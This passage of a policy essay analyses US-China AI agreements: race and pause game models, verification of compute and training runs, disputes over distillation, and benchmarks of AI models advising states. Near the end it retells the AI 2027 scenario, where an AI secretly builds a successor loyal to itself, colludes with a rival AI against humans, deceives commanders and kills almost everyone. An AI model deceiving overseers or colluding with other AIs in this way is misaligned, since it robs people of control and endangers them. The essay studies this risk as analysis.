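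An example with two equally advanced states, using figures from the paper, shows the size of the effect. Each attempt with the weaker version has a 45% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster, and otherwise achieves nothing. The powerful version achieves nothing only 5% of the time. After each period, each state has a 25% chance of learning enough to use the technology safely. With *e* at 0.3, the model gives these results:

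| Risk of disaster per use of the powerful version | Version both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Weaker | 9% |
| 20% | Powerful | 21% |
| 8% | Powerful | 8% |

Research that reduced the danger of the powerful version from 22% to 20% would more than double the danger of the race. The research would have to reduce the danger of the powerful version to about 8% to make the race safer than it was at the start.

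If *e* is 0.6, losing is so bad that both states use the powerful version even at 22%. The same research then reduces the chance of disaster from 23% to 21%. More hostile rivals face more danger overall, but they are more likely to benefit from small improvements in safety because they would use the powerful version anyway.

In the earlier worked example, a change in the states' beliefs about the danger was enough to make them break a shared pause. Here, the states can end up worse off even though the technology itself becomes safer.

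Autonomous weapons may be a real example of this. Stafford and colleagues write that major military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A modest improvement could convince governments that the weapons were safe enough to use, even though serious risks remained.

Not every safeguard against misuse would have this effect. Checking who uses a biology model does not make an army's own AI more reliable, so the check gives the army no new reason to use that AI. Better protection against theft might give it a reason, if the army had held back from using the AI partly for fear of theft.

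Sharing knowledge can also make a state less reckless. When enmity is high and the trailing state has technology good enough to gamble on, it may take risks that it would avoid if it caught up, so helping it would make the race safer. But if the trailing state is too weak or not hostile enough to gamble, helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous.

One way to limit the danger is to share knowledge only in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and its rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow. It would also go beyond a limited agreement, because it restricts what one side may build.

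### Open models and distillation

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back or control who downloads them. Many Chinese companies publish them anyway. ChinaTalk calls openness China's "secret sauce" because it has won Chinese models trust and users around the world, although it reduces their developers' revenue. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would therefore hurt China more than the United States, even if the same rule applied to both.

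American companies also benefit from Chinese openness. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen model to build a customer service agent, and its chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its own model on one from Moonshot.

In April 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating companies that use Chinese AI. The committees warned in letters that Chinese developers were copying American models and removing the safeguards, and that terrorists and criminals could use the results, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. In November the committees' Republican chairmen recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Yeni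 Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also wanted stronger domestic alternatives, since American open-weight models could not match the Chinese ones on price and performance. If American companies responded by releasing more powerful open-weight models, the United States would depend less on China, but criminals would have more models to choose from.

The copying that the committees described is a form of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". The agencies said the companies used a grey market of intermediaries to get around American restrictions, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of collecting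 more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Bessent threatened sanctions.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges had no basis in evidence or law. It said distillation is a normal technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of applying a double standard. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) adds that the ministry offered talks between the governments but threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies.

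Both positions have some basis. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but using false accounts to get around a company's terms is harder to defend. The governments had already discussed the problem in the Chinese city of Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. NDTV carried the report as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

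This dispute could damage an agreement on misuse because a safeguard against misuse can also hinder distillation. Stricter identity checks on American companies' customers would make it harder for criminals to use their models and for Chinese companies to distil them. Beijing could be as suspicious of such checks as of chip tracking. Washington also has grounds for suspicion. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of American models. American officials may find it hard to tell a Chinese customer with an innocent purpose from a military one.

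China's draft export controls contain the same conflict between security and openness. The commerce ministry warned about non-state actors, but it also promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development, which companies could proceed with after registering them. Technology that a company has already published would be exempt, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. These terms protect China's open-source industry, but unless officials refuse some registrations, criminals could still download new models as easily as before.

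The thresholds in the draft also leave gaps. One covers models that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth as many operations. Developers could stay just below another threshold, 2 trillion parameters, though a model could still be covered if it ranked among the world's ten best on some measure. Because published technology is exempt, companies also have a reason to release their strongest models before the rules take effect.

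Governments could reduce the conflict by restricting specific skills and leaving most open models alone. A model for customer service or coding doesn't need an expert virologist's knowledge to have great commercial value, so China would lose little from a ban on publishing models with that knowledge. Hacking skills are harder to separate, because models that are good at finding software flaws are also better programmers. The Chinese developers that have already weakened these skills or withheld weights evidently find the loss bearable in some cases.

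### Who and what counts as misuse

Some hackers work both for a government and for themselves, so an agreement on domestic misuse may not clearly cover them. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged twelve Chinese nationals with hacking. They included employees of a private company, i-Soon, and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors said Chinese security agencies had paid for stolen data, and that hackers had also broken into computers on their own initiative and looked for a buyer afterward. Beijing denies such accusations and makes its own against American agencies.

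Suppose both governments promise to keep AI models that can hack away from criminals. A government could still treat a contractor like i-Soon as an approved customer. If the contractor then robbed a foreign bank, the government could say that it had kept its promise and that a criminal had deceived it. The other government would struggle to tell whether this was true. Even a government that uses only its own staff can arm criminals by accident. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed.

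The governments could avoid arguing over who a hacker works for by agreeing on which targets are off limits. Each could promise to stop any AI-aided attack on hospitals or power grids that came from its territory, whoever was behind it. This promise would be harder to evade, but it would restrict the governments' own operations, so they would have more reason to refuse. Biological weapons pose less of a problem for an agreement, because a government has little to gain from letting private groups create a disease that could spread back to its own people.

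The two governments may also disagree about which acts are harmful. China designed its early AI rules to stop the technology from weakening its existing controls on information, according to Sheehan. Its draft export controls also reflect a broad idea of security. ChinaTalk found that some of them, including those on technology for minority languages, seemed meant mainly to protect state security. The Straits Times reports that the draft also covers large models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines to include information that could endanger social stability.

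A Chinese official may see using AI to write and spread criticism of the Communist Party as misuse, while most Americans see it as exercising a right. The House committees make the opposite complaint, that Chinese models may censor information for American users. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) also finds that the two countries disagree about the values AI rules should reflect.

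A loosely worded agreement could therefore fail when the governments tried to use it. If they had promised to share information about people who misuse AI, China might ask an American company to identify a dissident. The company would probably refuse, and China could call the refusal a breach. American companies might then hesitate to send warnings about real terrorists through the same channel.

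Brundage and Werner also warn that if American leaders use AI to stir up dissent in China, the Communist Party may come to see American AI as a threat to its survival and take extreme measures to compete. They suggest that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilise the party's rule. Some Americans would object to such a promise, but Washington could limit it to its own actions, without agreeing to help China find dissidents.

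The countries' views of AI risk overlap more than this disagreement suggests. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before President Trump revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American evidence. Each side may also act differently from what it writes in official documents.

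Negotiators could rely on that overlap by listing acts that both governments already treat as serious crimes, such as making a pathogen, breaking into a power grid or stealing from a bank. The obligations would not mention speech or use the word "misuse". A short list would miss some harms, and the governments would have to add to it as AI developed new abilities. But each government would know what it had promised, and neither could use the agreement to demand help against its critics.

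## Detecting and answering a broken agreement

### When the threat of a race keeps a promise

Even a clearly worded agreement will fail if one side expects to gain by breaking it. No court will punish the breach, so the other side must. Its simplest threat is to abandon the agreement and race from then on.

Suppose two states choose every year whether to keep an agreement. A state gets *T* in a year when it defects alone, *C* when both cooperate and *R* when both race, with *T* > *C* > *R*. (In this section, *C* is the payoff from cooperating, not the loss from a catastrophe.) As before, δ is the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's.

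A state that always cooperates gets *C* every year, which adds up to *C*/(1 − δ). A state that defects gets *T* once and *R* every year after that, or *T* + δ*R*/(1 − δ) in all. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*R*. Rearranged, the condition is:

δ ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*)

The fraction is a state's gain from cheating divided by the drop in its payoff once the rival starts racing too.

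In the earlier worked example, state A put both sides' chance of AI failure at 2%, which made racing alone worth 0.90, a shared pause 0.50 and a shared race 0.41. If the contest starts afresh each year, A keeps the pause when δ is at least 0.40/0.49, or about 0.82. A expects 5 from cooperating and 4.59 from cheating when δ is 0.9, but 1.67 and 1.86 when δ is 0.7.

If A puts the rival's chance of failure, but not its own, at 30%, a shared race is worth −0.15, and a δ of 0.38 is enough. Distrust of the rival's AI therefore makes the pause easier to enforce, provided the rival learns of that distrust.

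Slow detection weakens the threat. If *n* years pass before the rival responds, the cheater collects *T* in each of them, and δ<sup>*n*</sup> must be at least (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*). The smallest δ that keeps A in the agreement then rises:

| Years before the rival responds | A trusts both AIs equally | A distrusts the rival's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

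Fast detection helps in the same way. A state with a δ of 0.7 would cheat if the rival took a year to respond, but not if it took six months. Hidden capabilities are dangerous for this reason, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms showed.

The risk that a first breach will be decisive weakens an agreement more than delay does. Let *d* be the chance that a year of cheating settles the contest, so that the cheater keeps getting *T* whatever the rival does. The condition becomes δ(1 − *d*) ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*). If A trusts both AIs equally, it will not stay in the agreement when *d* is above 18%, however patient it is. If A distrusts the rival's AI, the limit is 62%.

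The two sides may also be unwilling to punish a breach with permanent racing, since both would gain by returning to the agreement. Governments sometimes keep a treaty after finding a breach, as Washington did with Soviet violations (see "What earlier agreements between rivals show").

### How much monitoring a pause needs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers an agreement in which a leading country and a follower pause their most advanced AI development but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still, because 81% of its progress at first comes from picking up what the leader already knows, and there is less left to pick up as the gap closes. If the follower secretly resumed development, the leader would have those 12 months to detect the violation and respond before being overtaken.

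Gan values survival at 1 and control over powerful AI at 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs are:

| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
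| It pauses while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own programme, and it has good reason to, because its payoff is 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it waits. The cheater's payoff is then 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival discovers the breach in time. Cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This low a chance is enough because the cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails. The minimum chance of timely detection is the same fraction, (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), as the minimum weight on the future in the repeated game.

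In the model, monitoring turns up evidence of a breach *m* times a month on average. The chance of a finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* is 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring must reach at least this rate to deter cheating.

The upper bound is the most monitoring the countries will accept. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so the bound is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The two bounds meet when the window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperating raises it.

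Even if a 32% chance of detection deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require about 0.19 findings a month, and each country would lose 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### Why the response window shrinks

The follower stays six months behind while both countries keep the pause, but the leader's response window still gets shorter. Gan assumes that the world keeps building data centres and that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating in month 24 has the same knowledge as in month 0 but far more chips.

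| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, when the window passes 6.89 months.

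That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold through month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If a country needs a month to restart its programme, the agreement ends four months earlier, and if computing power doubles every three months, it can hold only until month 10.9. The countries can extend the agreement by also promising to do equal safety research and checking that both do it. In one example, this makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

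Rivals that are closer to each other have less time to detect and answer a violation. A follower with as much computing power as the leader does most of its own research, and that research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It would overtake the leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could never start at Gan's baseline cost, but it could at half that cost.

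If the two are level in capability as well, a cheater is ahead from its first day. Whether an agreement can hold then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If it must equal 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, no agreement is possible.

Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and no evidence supports the values given to survival and control. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, although in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Even when both bounds allow cooperation, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each country will race if it expects the other to.

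When states trust AI more, their threat to answer a breach by racing can become more believable, but the pause can also become less valuable to them. In a version where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather wait than answer a breach, so its threat is not believable. Safety research makes racing less deadly as the pause goes on, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement collapses almost at once.

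### What inspection can give away

Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources that monitoring uses. Inspections can also harm a state by revealing its weaknesses to a rival. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

In this model, one state could secretly arm and the other wants to be sure that it doesn't. An agreement requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. For example, an inspection that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack it.

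If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspected state could accept more inspection, at no risk to itself, until cheating had no chance of success. Fear of cheating therefore only partly explains why agreements are rare.

Iraq shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman say Iraq did this because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and this failure contributed to the war in 2003.

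States can avoid the conflict if they can check an agreement from outside, with satellites and spies. That works when cheating is easy to see or brings little benefit. For example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less checking than a ban, because one extra weapon gives less of an advantage when the rival has 100 than when it has none. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods.

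AI resembles both. A big data centre is about as easy to find as a warship, but the software inside it may serve civilian customers one day and the armed forces the next. Inspectors would also be close to customers' data and the developer's methods. An inspection at a commercial site should worry a government less than one at a military site, but an agreement that excluded military sites would leave an obvious place to cheat.

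In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. States that used to expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections.

### What inspectors can check

Most plans for verifying AI agreements start with computing power. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), developers need huge amounts of it to train the most advanced models, and the equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Satellites can track data centre construction without anyone's permission, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using them as one check among several.

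Inspectors need access to data centres to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that they could start immediately, using visits to count the chips and cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips could instead report their own location, which would mean fewer visits, but both sides would have to trust the reporting device.

A count of chips doesn't show whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from 2026, proposes a way to find out without giving the inspecting state the owner's secrets:

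1. Devices on the data centre's network record its traffic. The owner keeps the records and sends the inspecting state only a hash of each one, a short code that hides the contents but would expose any later change.
2. The inspecting state picks some records at random.
3. The owner opens those records in a secure computer system inside its own building. The system checks them against the agreed rules and reports only the result. (AI might do some of this checking; see "Using AI to negotiate, inspect or referee".)

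Random checks can work even when they are rare. If inspectors examine one record in every 1,000 and can always recognise a false one, an owner that falsifies 380 records has about a 32% chance of being caught, which is as much as Gan's example requires. At 3,000 false records, the chance is 95%. A data centre may handle millions of tasks a day, so it would be hard to hide a long training run by falsifying records.

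The devices are a weak point because either side could tamper with them. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips. Under the draft, each side would therefore check the other's processors, and they would rely on shared parts only where those are simple enough for both to inspect.

False alarms are another problem, because a hash may fail to match either when an owner cheats or when a stray particle changes one bit of memory. The inspecting state would soon end the agreement if it treated every mismatch as a breach, but it would make cheating safe if it accepted every excuse. The draft suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of deeper investigations that ends by establishing whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate breach. Without such a process, a threat to race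 permanently would be dangerous, since a 5% chance each year of an uncorrected false alarm would end the average agreement after 20 years, even if nobody ever cheated.

None of this finds a data centre that the owner never declared. The draft doesn't address this problem, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges for AI agreements. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that an early nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. Its stronger successor had no known major failures. Baker also warns that weak monitoring makes a state more likely to cheat first, because it fears that its rival will.

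Better algorithms are harder still to police, because inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI by limiting the size of training runs and tracking chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates such a halt, also wants to restrict some research. MIRI's *Summary* explains that better algorithms and hardware will make it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power. A limit on training runs would therefore become less effective each year.

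Inspectors also have no dependable way to measure how a model will behave. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that arms control relies on physical measurements that each side's experts can confirm for themselves. No equivalent test shows beforehand whether an AI system will do harm. A limit on developers' computing power is therefore much easier to check than a safety standard for their models.

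### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a broad pause is "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

Under the plan, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. Each moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other can audit. Developers there keep improving AI under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, which they use to work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

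The group estimates that auditors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the plan's contributors. The group assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5% and trains dangerous AI on it. It calculates that a hidden project that small would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That is far longer than Gan's 12 months, but the two figures measure different things. Gan's is the time a follower needs to overtake a paused leader that is six months ahead, while the AI Futures Project's is the time a small hidden project needs to become powerful enough to settle the contest. If overtaking is enough to win, Gan's figure is the one to worry about.

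In an interview reported in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo described the same danger as Gan. If the agreement broke down, the countries might race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they had when it began. *Additional research for Plan A* says the researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder". An alternative, limiting computing power itself, would be easier to enforce.

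Kokotajlo proposes making the build-up reversible. Each country could have a switch to disable data centres that the other built after the agreement. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. If this worked, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they started with if the agreement broke down. But a state that planned to cheat would have a reason to disable its rival's data centres first, and a false alarm could lead a nervous government to do the same.

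Under Plan A, developers would also publish their research, and companies in other countries would catch up. That should reduce the fear of one side taking control, but it might also shorten the response window, because the United States and China would become near-equals, and in Gan's model near-equals have less time to answer a breach. The plan's pause lasts about five years, while Gan's baseline agreement lasts less than two. Plan A could outlast Gan's baseline if its monitoring is cheap enough. Rodriguez and Cox report that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, but Gan's monitoring cost is not in dollars, so the two costs can't be compared.

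Verifying an agreement would not settle which country benefits from it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The plan's own estimate is a 5% to 20% chance that something like it happens.

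### Why a narrow agreement needs less checking

An agreement on domestic misuse doesn't restrict the race, so a state can't deter a breach by threatening to start racing. It can only threaten to withdraw its cooperation under the agreement, for example by dropping its own safeguard or no longer sharing warnings. These punishments are much weaker, but they may be enough because the temptation to break the agreement is weaker too.

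The safeguard from the earlier example gives the state that adopts it a benefit of 3 and its rival a benefit of 2. If it costs 2, each state adopts it out of self-interest, so neither needs to check that the other has done so.

If the safeguard costs 3.2, a state gains 0.2 by dropping it for a year. Suppose the rival would permanently drop its own safeguard if it detected this, and that δ is 0.9. The cheater would then lose 1.8 in every later year, a loss worth 16.2 now, so a yearly detection chance of about 1.2% is enough to deter it. If the safeguard costs 4, the gain from a year of cheating is 1 and the later loss is worth 9, so the chance must be about 11%.

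Gan's pause needs a 32% chance of detecting a breach within the first 12 months, and then within a window that keeps shrinking. The narrow agreement can work with a lower chance because a single breach isn't decisive. A rival that misses the breach this year can still find it and respond next year. This advantage would disappear if a single failure could be disastrous. A model that helped terrorists start an epidemic might do its harm before anyone noticed that a safeguard was missing, and no later punishment would undo it.

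Some checks on misuse don't require access to a data centre. A tester can pose as an anonymous customer and ask a model for help with a pathogen, or download an open model and see whether its safeguards can be removed. Each government could test the other's public models this way without permission.

A company's protection of its model weights is harder to check from outside. A rival that tested the protection would be trying to steal the model, so the states might instead have an auditor confirm that each company meets a common standard. Hacking tools also need closer checks, because a government may gain a good deal by letting a favoured contractor keep them.

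If rivals agree to warn each other about accidents, a government that receives no warning can't tell whether nothing has happened or its rival has hidden something. Hiding an accident is risky, though, because the other side may mistake the accident for an attack. A government could also send a false warning to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. The two sides could agree in advance which records to hand over after a warning, such as the AI agent's instructions and a log of what it did. They would check those records only after an incident, which is far less intrusive than auditing every data centre.

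Even limited checks could make stronger ones easier to accept later. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. The Soviet Union and the United States, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. For AI, Baker recommends starting with a small system that governments can expand.

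## Using AI to negotiate, inspect or referee

A state that trusts its own AI and doubts its rival's word might let AI do some of the work that an agreement otherwise leaves to trust. What the two states would have to trust instead depends on the job:

| Job | What each state must trust |
|---|---|
| Adviser or negotiator | Its own AI, to understand the rival and serve its own government |
| Inspector | One system, to judge secret records correctly and not reveal them |
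| Referee | One system, to decide which actions by either country's AI may go ahead |

### An adviser for each side

An AI adviser could help a state in a stag hunt. With the original payoffs, state A should hold back if *p*, the chance that B will hold back, is above 50%. Suppose A first puts *p* at 40%. Its AI, which forecasts B's choices correctly 80% of the time, then predicts that B will hold back. This raises A's estimate to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%, so A holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same forecast would not change A's choice.

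In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman said that once the technology is mature, rival states could each train their own AI adviser to make accurate predictions. He expects these separately trained advisers to agree, as scientists of different religions agree about when dinosaurs lived. He thinks agreement is harder in the early years, because a state that is behind can't build an adviser good enough to check the leader's claims, and the leader may not want to hand over its best model, which gives it much of its bargaining power.

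A trusted adviser also gains influence over the government it advises. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, that influence leads to disaster. The American company OpenBrain finds signs that its model Agent-4 is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Soon Agent-5 is advising senior American officials. When China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, the president turns them down because America is winning.

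The two countries do eventually make a deal:

1. In 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing. The two systems have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.
2. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and both countries arm quickly.
3. In 2029 the AIs propose a way to end the build-up. They will jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want both countries to flourish, and it will replace them both.
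4. America replaces its Agent-5 chips under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The monitors could confirm that the old chips had gone, but not what the new system wanted.

The story assumes that both AIs are misaligned, that they can make and keep a secret bargain, and that officials follow advice they can no longer check. The AI Futures Project admits it is guessing about the strategy of systems more capable than people, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

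The first assumption may be more likely to hold than it seems. If each AI had a 5% chance of being disloyal, both would be disloyal in one case in 400 if the chances were independent, but in one case in 20 if the same training flaw always affected both. The agreement between advisers that Shulman hopes for could then come from a shared flaw, and both governments might mistake that agreement for proof that the advice was good.

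The AI Futures Project thinks a jointly designed successor AI could work if developers first learned to align superintelligence, because they could then align the successor to a treaty. Each country would gradually replace its systems while the other watched. If a country broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeyed the treaty. Once someone had solved the problem of trusting the AI, the two states would need little trust in each other.

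In the scenario's other ending, the American AI is loyal to the committee that controls it, but China's AI is still misaligned. The United States gives the Chinese AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation, so even in this ending one party to the bargain is an AI pursuing its own goals.

### How models have advised in tests

Researchers can't yet test advisers like Agent-5, but they have tested ordinary models. *GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, began with 1,612 entries from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's catalogue of AI risks. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 that involved several parties making choices, match each with one or more of six standard games, and write a story for every match. GPT-5.1 then rejected stories that were unrealistic or didn't fit their game. That left 1,535 stories, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and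 317 stag hunts. As a check, two people sorted 30 stories by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed with each other on 26.

In one story, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended faster deployment.

The researchers tested 15 models from seven American and Chinese developers, with the same model advising both sides. They counted an outcome as socially better if it gave the two sides the highest total payoff. The models reached that outcome 61% of the time, but they varied widely:

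| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 61% |

The models' advice changed with how the games were presented. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the rate of socially better outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A government might therefore get different advice from its AI depending on whether it describes a choice in words or as a table of payoffs.

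Promises could also do harm in the game of chicken, where models often drove straight on after learning that the other side would swerve. Collisions rose from 6% of cases to 26% when the two sides could exchange messages, and to 38% when they could sign contracts.

A model that scores well is not necessarily a good adviser to a state. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a model that recommends restraint puts the joint result ahead of its client's. If one government followed Claude Opus 4.5 and the other followed Grok 4.1 Fast, the first would usually hold back while the second advanced. A government that noticed this might look for a more ruthless model. The stag hunt scores are more worrying, because several leading models advised against restraint even though it serves both clients as long as each expects it of the other. But every game was played only once, which leaves out the threat of retaliation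 that helps real states cooperate.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test, in which AI models advise real countries. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of 151 expert-written scenarios five times. In the 25 arms control scenarios, a state had to decide whether to cooperate with an agreement. GLM-4.7 advised against cooperating 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69%, compared with 41% for ERNIE 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least aggressive advisers in a crisis, but it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

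The models' advice often changed when a question was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times on 65% of the arms control questions and only 43% of the crisis questions. The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. In a crisis, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since the two countries have different forces and doctrines.

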